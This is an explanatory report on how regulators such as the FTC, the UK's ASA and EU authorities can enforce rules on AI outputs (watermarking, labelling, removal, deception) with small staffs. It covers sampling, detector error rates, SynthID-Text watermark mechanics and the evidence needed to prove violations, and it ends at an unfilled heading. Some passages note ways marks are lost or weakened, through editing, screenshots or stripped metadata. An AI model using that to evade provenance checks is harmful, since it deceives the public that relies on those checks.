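# Enforcing rules on AI outputs with limited regulatory resources

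## What has to be policed, and with what resources

An output rule is a legal duty about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces. It may require the firm behind an image generator to mark its pictures as machine-made, require an advertiser to put a visible notice on them, or forbid anyone from using them to deceive people. Some output rules are new, like the transparency duties that the European Union began to apply on 2 August 2026. Others are older consumer protection laws that also cover AI.

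Enforcement falls mostly to existing agencies that already had full workloads. They developed their methods on false advertisements and faulty products, where a violation took effort and money. Generative AI removes most of the effort. People and firms now produce text, images, audio and video by the billion, while the agencies have staffs in the hundreds or low thousands who must also enforce many other laws. Even with ten times the budget, they would leave nearly every output unexamined. An agency can choose where to use its limited staff time, and try to do so in a way that leads firms it never contacts to comply as well.

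### The rules, and the path of one image

Output rules come in four main kinds. A marking rule requires a mark, a machine-readable sign of AI origin such as a watermark hidden in the pixels or signed data attached to the file. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires firms offering generative systems to build marks into what those systems produce. A labelling rule requires a label, a notice that people can see or hear. The same article requires whoever publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both duties are based on the idea that people have a right to know when a machine made something that could pass for real.

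A removal rule imposes no duty until somebody complains. The US Take It Down Act, for example, requires websites to take down intimate images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, after a person reports them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, investigates and sues sites that don't comply. The last kind of rule is a plain ban on deception. In 1938 Congress gave the FTC authority over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which covers a seller who passes off an AI-made video as the testimony of a real customer.

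Policing lies about AI products is different from policing AI outputs, though the two are easy to confuse. The FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when independent testing put the figure at 53 percent. That case concerned a sales claim, not anything an AI system had produced.

Several parties can owe duties for a single output, such as an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent surgeon holding up a knee brace. The model developer, which trained the image model, may owe nothing for this picture under Article 50, because the marking duty applies to the system people use and not to the underlying model. However, the developer is often best placed to build in a watermark. The system provider, which offers a usable product under its own name, on its own model or someone else's, must mark the picture.

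A firm that sells knee braces then types the request, downloads the picture and runs it as an advertisement. The firm is the publisher, meaning it puts the output before an audience (EU law would usually call it the "deployer"). If the picture counts as a deepfake, the firm could have to label it, and in any case it must not use the invented surgeon to mislead buyers about the brace. Finally, a social network carries the advertisement. The platform may have no duties regarding the surgeon. If the picture were a fake nude of a real patient, the platform would have to remove it on request. A legislature could also require platforms to keep marks intact or display their own labels.

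One company can operate at several of these stages. Google trains models, offers products built on them and owns YouTube. A teenager who posts from a phone is also a publisher, at least in the everyday sense, and whether a law applies to the teenager depends on how it treats private and non-commercial use. The number of parties grows along the path, from a small group of developers to millions of people who post things, and the cost of enforcing a rule grows with it.

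### What the FTC has to work with

The FTC had $383.6 million and 1,100 full-time posts for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. For fiscal 2027 it asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts, roughly its 2025 level. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the news service MLex (2026) that expensive lawsuits and the need to hire economists, lawyers and paralegals justified the increase. A House appropriations subcommittee instead chose to keep funding at about $384 million, according to the advocacy group American Principles Project's *Fund the FTC*.

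About half of this money goes to antitrust. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* set aside $194.6 million and 551 posts for consumer protection, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* raises that to $213.7 million and 583 posts. Of those 583 posts, 145 are for support work, 71 for privacy and identity protection, 74 for financial practices and 75 for marketing practices. Advertising Practices, a natural place for cases about deceptive AI content, has 69 posts and $17.3 million to cover all kinds of misleading advertising. The agency as a whole has duties under more than 80 laws.

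In fiscal 2025 the FTC filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and issued nine administrative ones, which it brings before its own tribunal. That makes 49 new complaints, or about one for every twelve consumer protection posts. The ratio is low largely because contested cases take so much work, and the staff also run old cases, write guidance and check on past defendants. That year, more than 9.2 million reports from the public entered the database that the FTC shares with other law enforcers. Many of those reports concern the same frauds, and others describe matters outside the FTC's reach, so the agency could not be expected to sue over each one. Still, it opened only about one case per 190,000 reports, and that was before its new system for Take It Down complaints had begun to add more.

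### Who enforces the European rules

The EU divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. National market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints to check products and now AI systems, enforce most of Article 50. According to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, order corrections and impose penalties, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. Under an exception in Article 75 of the Act, the AI Office is broadly responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It would thus usually handle a chatbot from one of the large AI companies, while a national authority would handle a small app built on another company's model,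 or an advertiser who omits a label.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion would risk a fine of up to €3 billion. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add their marks, so the marking duty has applied in full for only a few days.

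Not every country has an authority in place to impose such a fine. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27. In a fuller count published on 17 June, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the Act, reported that nine states had named both authorities the Act requires, twelve had named one or had a bill or an announcement pending, and six had named neither. Of the five most populous members, only Italy was among the nine.

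That count slightly understates how ready states are to enforce output rules. Article 50 can be enforced without the second authority on the institute's list, the notifying authority, which supervises the bodies that test and certify high-risk AI systems. Spain is in the middle group because it lacks a notifying authority, but it has had a dedicated AI supervisory agency since 2023. Most of the other states in that group, including Germany and France, had only draft laws.

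Later figures look better but use a looser measure. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 30 European countries as of 1 September and found 41 market surveillance authorities, with Bulgaria's arrangements still undefined. His map shows a lead body for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which had appointed none in June. Either those countries made appointments over the summer or the map includes bodies that expect to be appointed. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* takes its total from an initial list of all the authorities that states had notified. That list may include financial regulators, data protection offices and electoral bodies, and few of the 2,000 probably have anyone checking synthetic images.

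None of these counts covers staff. The Act requires states to give their authorities adequate money, people and technical means, but naming an authority in law doesn't show that it has them, and sometimes it is unclear whether a state has named one at all. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025. A year later, four days after the transparency duties took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that member states' representatives were still sharing early experience of market surveillance when they met on 18 November in the AI Board, the Act's coordinating body. The safest estimate for late 2026 is that at least nine states, and probably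 well over half, had named an authority that could act on Article 50. The number that had assigned staff to it is unknown.

The EU is also short of enforcement staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most capable models. By September, the AI Office had about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times figure cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These people study the dangers of advanced models and are not responsible for checking images for watermarks, but the figures give a sense of how many staff the EU devotes to AI enforcement.

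### Minutes per item

Such staffs would have little time for each item if they tried to read even a small share of what they regulate. Suppose one large platform receives 10 million uploads a day and an agency wants to look at 1% of them. That is 100,000 items a day, or 700,000 over a seven-day week. If the staff in all 551 of the FTC's consumer protection posts for 2026 worked on nothing else for eight hours a day, five days a week, and took no leave, they would have 1,322,400 minutes a week, or about 1.9 minutes per item. The 69 people in Advertising Practices alone would have about 14 seconds per item.

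A reviewer can notice in fourteen seconds that a picture has no label, but needs far longer to establish that an AI system made it, that the law required a label in this case, and who published it. If a proper review takes half an hour (again an illustration), the same 69 people can review 5,520 items a week, or about one upload in 12,700. This covers only one platform and leaves no staff time for writing complaints about what the reviewers find.

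Software can help find violations, and any serious programme will use it. But if it flags suspect items faster than lawyers can pursue them, the backlog will move to the lawyers. The FTC files 49 new complaints a year across all of consumer protection, so it would reach the limit of the cases it can bring long before it had dealt with every violation, however good its detection became.

### Why the number of cases is a poor measure

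Direct action, then, will correct only a tiny share of violations. Nearly all compliance has to come from firms the agency has never contacted, or from a change at one firm that alters millions of outputs at once. An output-rule programme should therefore aim for a high compliance rate and less harm. The compliance rate is the share of outputs subject to the rule that satisfy it.

An agency's case count can fall while compliance rises. In a hypothetical country, 10 million items required a label last year, 6 million carried one, and the agency brought 40 cases. This year 20 million items require a label, 16 million carry one, and the agency has brought ten cases. Compliance has risen from 60% to 80%, but the agency looks less diligent because its case count has dropped by three quarters.

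Harm can change independently of both the compliance rate and the number of unlabelled items. In the example, 4 million items are unlabelled in each year because growth in volume cancelled out the better compliance rate. Whether the public is worse off depends on which items those are. Unlabelled pictures of sunsets do little harm, but a fake recording of a candidate released the night before an election can do more than all of them together, and so can an invented doctor who talks people out of taking their medicine. An agency that pursued only the compliance rate would be tempted to target the sunset pictures, because they are plentiful and their makers rarely hire lawyers.

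Cases also vary in size. An order that makes a system provider switch on watermarking for every user counts as one case, and so does a settlement with a single influencer over one post. Money totals can mislead too, because one case can dominate them. The FTC won orders worth more than $1.8 billion in refunds and surrendered profits in fiscal 2025, but a single settlement with Amazon, about Prime subscriptions, provides for $1.5 billion in refunds. A year without a settlement that large would look like a steep drop in enforcement even if every other firm behaved as before.

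Enforcement cases are still useful because firms that never see anyone punished will conclude that they can break the rules without consequence. A count of cases is also easy to compile and hard to fake. But it measures only what the agency did, and a legislature that rewards a high count will get more small, easy cases against publishers who settle immediately.

An agency can measure compliance directly with a small staff, because the precision of a random sample depends on the sample's size and hardly at all on the platform's. If an agency draws 1,000 items at random from those that require a label and finds that 700 carry one, the true rate lies within about three percentage points of 70%, with 95% confidence, whether the platform holds a million such items or a billion. At half an hour per item, the review takes 500 hours, or about a week for a dozen people. A second sample, drawn in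 proportion to views, would come closer to measuring harm, since most uploads reach almost nobody. Identifying which items require a label is harder. Violating items are by definition unlabelled, and if reviewers fail to recognise them as AI-made, they drop out of the denominator and the measured compliance rate is too high.

The FTC's budget documents show how far current practice is from this. The agency reports complaints filed, orders won, refunds paid and publications issued. The nearest it comes to a compliance figure is a review of more than 360 matters, which checked whether about 1,700 defendants it had already caught were obeying the orders against them. It gives no estimate of the share of everyone else who follow the law.

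## Finding violations and proving them

Most agencies begin with complaints, which cost little to collect and come from people who already think something is wrong. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded body that judges advertisements against a written code, resolved 40,119 complaints about 25,397 cases in 2025, according to its *2025 Complaints and Cases by Media*. It closed 22,220 of the cases (87%) without investigating them, took informal action in 2,728, and upheld the complaint after a formal investigation in 279.

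Complaints tend to be about content that many people see. Television drew about four complaints per case in 2025 and online advertising barely more than one, so an online advertisement shown to a narrow audience may never reach anyone who would bother to complain. A worse problem for output rules is that someone fooled by a cloned voice doesn't know there is anything to report, so the public will mostly report the fakes that didn't fool them. Complaints work better for removal rules, because the subject of a fake nude knows that it is fake.

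An agency can also pose as a customer. It can buy the advertised product, or open an account with an image generator, request images and check whether the files are marked. The ASA used a similar method to study who sees advertisements for gambling, alcohol and other age-restricted products. The *2024 Annual Report* from the ASA and the committees that write the advertising code (CAP) describes five browsing profiles, two of them set up as children's, that visited websites and YouTube channels popular with under-18s. Over three months the profiles received 82,657 advertisements, including 50 for age-restricted products that were shown to the child profiles.

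The results of such tests depend on what the testers choose to try. Testers who request a thousand pictures of dogs won't discover that the mark disappears when a user exports a video. A provider that recognised the agency's account could also treat it better than other customers' accounts, so testers should use ordinary ones. Test prompts also show only how a system behaves, not what publishers later do with its outputs.

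Automated scanning covers far more material than manual review, but it detects only what it was designed to find, and only where the agency can collect data. Its errors are also systematic. *Evaluating AI Models for Food and Alcohol Advertisement Classification Against Human Benchmarks* found that AI models matched human reviewers well on simple features of an advertisement but less well on its marketing strategy, and that they regularly applied some labels too often and others too rarely. An agency that relied on such a scanner would keep catching the same kinds of violators.

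### Estimating the compliance rate

An agency cannot use any of these sources to estimate what share of outputs comply, because an item's chance of appearing in them is related to whether it breaks the rule. If complaints double, violations may have doubled, or a newspaper may have printed the address of the complaint form. In a random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so the share of violations in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all outputs.

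The number of items to draw, *n*, depends on the acceptable margin of error, *e*, and the true compliance rate, *p*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The agency doesn't know *p* in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample size. For a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 384.2, so the agency needs 385 items. If each took half an hour to review, five people could finish in a week. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the sample, to 1,537.

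In practice the work is larger, because all 385 items must be ones the rule covers. If, for example, one upload in 20 needed a label, staff would have to sort through about 7,700 uploads to find them. To get a separate figure for each of five platforms, an agency would need 385 items from each. A margin of five points is also too wide when violations are rare. Measuring a violation rate of about 2% to within one point takes about 750 items.

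Random sampling is a poor way to catch violators, because most of the sampled items will comply and most of the violations will be trivial. An agency needs random samples to measure how well its enforcement is working, but it needs another source to find cases.

### How the ASA scans advertisements

The ASA has combined the two. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects advertisements from social media, search engines and other websites, using public sources, its own monitoring tools and purchased or private data sets. Machine-learning models pick out those that concern a given topic or seem to have a particular problem. According to an ASA briefing note, staff then receive a weekly list of likely violations with an explanation of each. They decide which ones break the code, and contact the advertiser or ask the platform to take the advertisement down. What they learn goes back into the system.

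The system processed 28 million advertisements in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* reports 59.6 million for 2025, and says the ASA's data scientists identified 68 of that year's 298 formal rulings (23%). In 2024 the system led to 41 rulings, nearly 15%. It accounted for a much larger share of the 33,903 advertisements amended or withdrawn that year, at 94%, with 6% coming from complaints. A single scan can find thousands of similar advertisements, while each formal ruling needs its own investigation.

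The ASA hasn't published an equivalent percentage for 2025, when the number of advertisements amended or withdrawn fell to 22,383. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* (2026) attributes all of these to the system, but ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* attributes them to the ASA's work as a whole. All but 399 of the advertisements were for prescription-only medicines, so the total mostly reflects one campaign and provides little evidence of how well the system works on other subjects.

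Formal investigations are still expensive, even with scanning. In 2025 one cost the ASA £1,227 on average, about 20 times as much as closing a case without further inquiry. The ASA has instead shifted staff time to proactive work, which rose from 5% of its regulatory resources in 2012 to 45% in 2025, while the share for complaints fell from 67% to 38%.

The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) provides the best evidence on the system's accuracy, from a trial on alcohol advertising. Staff collected about 6,000 advertisements and gave a large language model the alcohol rules, examples from past rulings and the principles that human reviewers apply. The model flagged likely violations. Specialists reviewed every flagged advertisement, as well as a sample of the others to estimate how many problem advertisements the model had missed. About 40% of the flagged advertisements were possible violations, and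 the model caught about 65% of the problem advertisements.

Suppose, as an illustration close to what the ASA found, that 240 of 6,000 advertisements have possible problems. With those error rates, the model flags 390 advertisements, including 156 of the 240, and misses the other 84. Reviewers who looked at 390 advertisements picked at random would find only about 16 with problems, so the model lets them find roughly ten times as many per hour. But 40% of the flagged advertisements have problems, and an official who mistook that for the overall violation rate would overestimate it by a factor of ten. One who divided 156 by 6,000 would get 2.6% instead of 4%. The sample of unflagged advertisements corrects for these errors. It let the ASA estimate that 96% of the alcohol advertisements its system could collect very likely complied, give or take a percentage point.

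The same approach can check whether enforcement worked. After the ASA ruled in 2023 against airlines that had called flying "sustainable" or "eco-friendly", it scanned about 140,000 airline advertisements and found five clear violations. Even if the software had missed the same share of violations as in the alcohol trial, the true number would have been about eight.

The trial also covered alcohol-free drinks, and about 48% of those advertisements had possible problems, nearly all because they lacked a clear statement of alcoholic strength. Few viewers would notice such an omission or complain about it, and the same is probably true of a missing AI label. But a missing AI label is harder for software to detect, because the software must first establish that an AI system made the picture, whereas it can already tell that an advertisement is for beer.

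### Detecting AI origin

A mark detector looks for a signal that a particular provider deliberately added. In text, for example, the provider can have its model slightly favour words that a secret key picks out, and a detector with the key can count them. A style detector estimates whether a machine produced the writing or picture by comparing it with known human and machine examples. It appeals to agencies because it needs no help from providers, but a user can often defeat it by asking the model to write differently. OpenAI withdrew its style detector in 2023 because of low accuracy.

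Workado sold a detector that judged text by its style. It scored 53% in testing, against the 98% Workado advertised. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, but customers submitted marketing copy. The final order, which the FTC approved 3-0, bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. Each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

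An agency that buys a detector should ask for more than a single accuracy figure. If 2% of a collection of texts were AI-made, a program that labeled every text human would be 98% accurate but detect none of the AI-made ones. The agency needs to know what share of AI content the detector catches and its false-positive rate, which is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags. Both should be measured on the kind of content the agency will check.

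The operator of a mark detector can choose its false-positive rate by setting how strong a signal counts as a match, but a stricter setting misses more marked text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini products, on two freely downloadable models. When set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector found 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens (words or word fragments, equivalent to about 150 English words) and 56% to 59% at 400.

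The detector performed little better than chance on computer code. Code leaves a model few choices of what to write next, which leaves little room for a watermark, and most of the samples were short. Over a quarter of the code samples came out identical with the watermark on or off. This is less of a problem for enforcement in the EU because the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from the marking duty, as DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains, though short prose is not exempt.

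Commercial detectors may do better than the simple scoring method Nemecek and his co-authors used. The public software also includes a trained detector, which they didn't test. But no provider has published the error rates of the detector it actually runs, so an agency can't yet reliably estimate how likely a result from one is to be wrong.

Editing weakens the signal further. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a simpler watermark and replaced 10% of the words in marked texts. Their detector could confirm the mark in only 24% of texts at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks signatories to watermark text longer than 200 tokens, but many reviews and social media posts are shorter than that or only a little longer. A provider can therefore follow the Code while most of its short texts cannot be identified with confidence. Delbianco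 and colleagues propose that detectors report "inconclusive" in such cases instead of yes or no.

### What a flag is worth

If few of the items are marked, most accusations can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. For example, a regulator might scan one million long posts with a detector that finds 59% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | If 20% of posts are marked AI text | If 2% are |
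|---|---|---|
| Marked posts | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct flags | 118,000 | 11,800 |
| False flags | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 55% |
| Marked posts missed | 82,000 | 8,200 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second column has far fewer marked posts to find and slightly more unmarked posts that it could flag by mistake.

A flag that is right 55% of the time is useful for deciding what to investigate. The ASA's reviewers worked with flags that were right about 40% of the time and considered the reviews worthwhile. But such a flag is far too weak to prove a violation, since an agency that fined everyone flagged would wrongly fine 9,800 people. Even if flags were right 94% of the time, as in the first column, the agency would make 8,000 false accusations.

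A flag is much more conclusive if the agency already has another reason for suspicion. At these settings, a flag makes the odds that a text is marked 59 times higher (59% divided by 1%). For a post picked at random from the second column, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at 59 to 49, the 55% in the table. If a former employee's account had already made it 50% likely that a firm's posts came from a marked AI system, the same flag would raise the probability to about 98%. So it makes sense to scan widely for leads, but to treat a flag as evidence only alongside facts that don't depend on the detector.

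Running more detectors can produce more false flags. Each provider marks text with its own keys and there is no shared detector, so an agency that doesn't know which system wrote a post may have to try several. If it ran ten, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, about 9.6% of unmarked posts would receive at least one false flag. In the 2% case, only about 11% of flagged posts would then be marked. An agency should decide in advance how many tests it will run and how it will correct for them. Otherwise staff may keep testing a suspect's posts until one comes back positive.

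The errors also affect some writers more than others. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar et al., 2026) reviews research in which students used AI only for permitted help with their essays. The model changed more of the words in essays by non-native English speakers, so those essays carried a stronger watermark and detectors wrongly flagged them more often. An agency that treated flags as proof would accuse these writers disproportionately, often when they had only used AI to correct their grammar.

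### From AI origin to a violation

To prove a violation, the agency must show more than that an AI system made a picture, because most AI-made pictures are legal without a label. It must also show that a labeling duty applied, that no exemption did, and who was responsible.

In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) explains that a deepfake can depict an invented person if that person could plausibly exist, so the invented surgeon in the knee brace advertisement can qualify. The picture must also falsely appear authentic to its likely audience. This test is objective, so the agency doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to mislead anyone. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but they are the best indication of how the Commission and national authorities will read the law.

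A small change to the advertisement could remove the duty. In examples from the guidelines cited by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an AI-generated picture of a product is a deepfake if it could mislead people about how the product looks or works. A real product shown against an AI-generated background isn't a deepfake, as long as the result doesn't mislead people about the product. The same detector could flag both advertisements because both contain AI-made material.

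Checking whether an exemption applies takes more investigation. Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, such as removing red-eye or correcting spelling, but they do if the system replaces a face. Publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to DLA Piper, the review counts only if the reviewer had the competence, time and authority to reject the text, and the exemption lapses if an AI system rewrites the text after the editor has signed off. None of this is visible in the published article, so an investigator would need the editing history.

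Finally, the agency must establish who was responsible. People who use AI privately have no labelling duty under Article 50, so the agency must show that the publisher acted in a commercial or professional capacity. The Commission's guidelines tell providers not to process information about the creator for the purpose of marking, so a detector can at most link the picture to an AI system, and the agency needs other records to link it to a firm.

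| What the agency must show | Records that can show it |
|---|---|
| An AI system made or altered the content | The original file with its metadata; the prompt; the provider's log of the request and output; a signed detector report |
| A duty applied | A dated copy of the post as the public saw it; the campaign brief; advertising accounts showing who paid and which countries the campaign targeted |
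| No exemption applied | The photograph or draft before editing; version history; the editor's comments and the time of approval |
| This party was responsible | Contracts between brand, advertising agency and influencer; account and payment records; licences between model developer and system provider |

Some of these records disappear quickly. A publisher can delete a post within minutes, and a provider may keep prompts for only a short time. Before asking anyone for an explanation, an agency should therefore save its own copy of the content and then order the firms involved to preserve their logs.

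Contracts and emails can change which company a regulator should pursue. If the brace maker's contract required its advertising agency to label all synthetic images, and the agency delivered this one as a photograph, the brace maker may be a poor defendant even though its name is on the advertisement. But it is a good defendant if emails show that it asked for the label to be removed.

Sometimes an agency doesn't need to prove that AI produced the content. To enforce a ban on deception, the FTC could show that the surgeon recommending the brace doesn't exist by asking the advertiser for the surgeon's name and medical licence. The case would be the same if the firm had hired an actor.

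Violations of marking rules are easier to prove than violations of labelling rules, because the agency can produce the evidence itself. If investigators request 385 realistic portraits through ordinary accounts, they know which system made each file, when, and from what prompt, so they don't have to trace an anonymous poster or guess where a picture came from. They can also choose requests that no exemption covers. If many of the files fail, the problem probably affects the system's other users too. Investigators still need a detector that can read the mark, which for a watermark usually means the provider's own.

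## Enforcing at the developer and system provider

Enforcing a marking rule usually takes the fewest resources when the agency targets the company that runs the AI system. If, for example, an image generator makes 5 million unmarked pictures a day, an agency could look for the people who post them or make one company switch on a watermark. Every new picture would then carry the mark, including those made by people who have never heard of the rule. A chokepoint is a stage like this, which many outputs pass through and few organisations control.

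Large providers are also easy to find. They have registered offices, paying customers and published documentation, whereas a publisher may be an anonymous account that suddenly disappears. Most large providers could pay a fine and still afford the engineers to fix the problem. Small providers have less to lose, because the maximum fine for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, not the higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). For example, a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €60,000.

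Marking at the source also covers outputs that nobody further along has a duty to label. In one of the guidelines' examples, someone makes deepfakes for a personal Christmas card. They don't have to label the deepfakes, because the use is private, but the provider must still mark them. If a picture from the card later circulates as a real photograph, anyone who checks the file may be able to find the mark.

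### Whom Article 50(2) binds

The marking duty in Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers of AI systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video. A provider can be a company, a public body or a person, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges money. A company that retrains another firm's system and releases it under a new brand becomes the provider of the new version, while the first firm remains responsible for the original.

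The duty applies to systems, not models. OpenAI therefore has it as the provider of ChatGPT, but a laboratory that only published a model for others to build on would not. The European Commission still encourages such laboratories to build marks into their models, because that makes compliance easier for everyone who uses the models. The duty covers open-source systems, but not a free model or other component that isn't a usable system by itself.

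A provider may rely on a watermark that came with the model or buy one from a specialist. A two-person app company might therefore comply by leaving its supplier's watermark switched on. But if the watermark doesn't work, the authorities will hold the app company responsible, not the supplier.

### What the provider has to build

Article 50(2) requires outputs to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as AI-made. "Machine-readable" means that software must be able to find and read the mark without human help. "Detectable" means that the provider must also give people who may see the content a way to check it, with a result they can understand, so a provider with an excellent watermark but no available detector breaks the law.

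The marks and detectors must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. This means that people must be able to get and understand a result, and the detector must tell the system's outputs from other content, even after ordinary changes such as cropping. It must also work alongside other providers' tools. The Act requires this only as far as it is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. A small firm can't use its staff's lack of skill as an excuse, because the European Commission treats feasibility as objective. But providers don't have to use experimental methods. An agency that finds a weak watermark may therefore have to show that a better one was available.

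Investigators need to know when a file was made as well as how. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply, and no provider has to mark anything generated before August. If a system launched in 2025 made one unmarked portrait in November 2026 and another on 4 December, only the second can be a violation.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these standards. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary document written by independent experts, provides it. Signatories promise to mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Signatories also promise to test their marks before launch, keep existing metadata marks on files that users upload, and forbid users from deliberately removing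 those marks.

The Code lets authorities use every signatory's detector for free, with no limit on the number of checks, though the general public may have to wait for access to text detectors, whose results are less reliable. A signatory that goes out of business must hand its detector to the authorities if nothing replaces it. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They could do this by running a shared detector, agreeing on a standard way to send queries, or adding a public signpost to each file that shows which detector to use. Any of these would reduce the need for enforcement staff to run one provider's detector after another, collecting false flags from each.

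About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and 266 by 18 November. Only 103 had signed the part for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the AI market the Code covers.

Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't prove compliance. Authorities will check signatories against the Code's list of measures. Other providers must show that their own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. This helps an agency with few technical staff, since it can judge most large providers against one document.

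### How the marks work

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. The provider signs it by computing a short code from the picture and its AI label, then locking that code with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to confirm that this provider signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The Code doesn't name a technology, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA, a standard developed by an industry coalition, meets the Code's description. Metadata is easy to lose because it isn't part of the picture itself. A screenshot doesn't capture it, and many social networks delete it when users upload a file.

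A watermark is hidden in the content itself, in the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a text. A language model normally draws each token at random, with more likely tokens having a better chance. Google's SynthID-Text, on which Anthropic based its watermark for Claude, has the model draw several candidates instead. It scores each candidate using a secret key and the few tokens before it, then chooses one through knockout rounds in which the higher score wins. The winner is still a token the model might have chosen without the watermark. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and checks whether they are higher than chance would explain.

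Delbianco and colleagues give a formula for the simplest version, in which two candidates meet in one round and each has a score of 0 or 1. The probability that the chosen token scores 1 is

1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4

where *C* is the probability that both draws produce the same token. In unmarked text, half of the tokens score 1. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words, *C* is 0.5 and the probability rises to 62.5%. If only one word is possible, *C* is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, so that word carries no signal.

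In a 400-token passage where every choice is between two equally likely words, about 250 tokens would score 1 on average if the text were marked, compared with 200 if it were unmarked. Chance alone would move the count by more than 20 only about one time in twenty, so a difference of 50 would be clear evidence of the mark. Measured detection rates are much lower because real writing contains many words that the model could hardly have chosen differently.

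### Fifty image generators before the law applied

The best evidence of what providers did voluntarily comes from *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). They chose 50 popular image generators from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and visitors can try them. They asked each system for at least two images, one of "A PhD student" and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they checked the images for marks with the available detection tools and read each system's documentation and any public code.

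They found marks in 19 of the 50 systems, and five of those marked only some of their images. Whether they found marks depended heavily on who had built the model.

| How the provider built the system | Systems | Systems with marks |
|---|---|---|
| On its own model | 10 | 8 |
| On another developer's model, through a paid connection or similar access | 15 | 6 |
| On a model hosted at Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
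| Under its own brand, without naming the model | 15 | 3 |

Marks often disappeared when one company built on another's model. Stability AI and OpenAI marked images in their own products, but firms that used their models didn't automatically get the same marks. Most systems with a named underlying model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies used an open-source watermarking tool, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found its watermark in some of the apps built on their models and not in many others.

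Money may explain some of this, since providers want to sell pictures that show no sign of their origin. Nine systems put a visible label on images, but five of them let users avoid it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. A provider that charges customers to remove a label has a reason to resist any rule requiring permanent labels.

The audit found 19 systems with marks, but the true number could have been higher. The tools would have missed any private watermark that had no public detector. Some systems also had no download button, and saving their images another way may have deleted the metadata. However, six of the 19 relied on metadata alone, which rarely survives sharing and wouldn't satisfy the Code for ordinary images. None of the 50 systems was breaking Article 50(2), because it didn't yet apply.

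An agency could repeat the exercise at little cost, because the researchers published their detection tool and a small team could rerun it on the same 50 systems now that the transition has ended. It could use the signatory list to decide where to look first. Of the ten companies that built products on their own models, only OpenAI and Google are among the 103 signatories for providers. The other eight, including Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI, may comply in other ways, but they have to show how.

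### The Claude watermark

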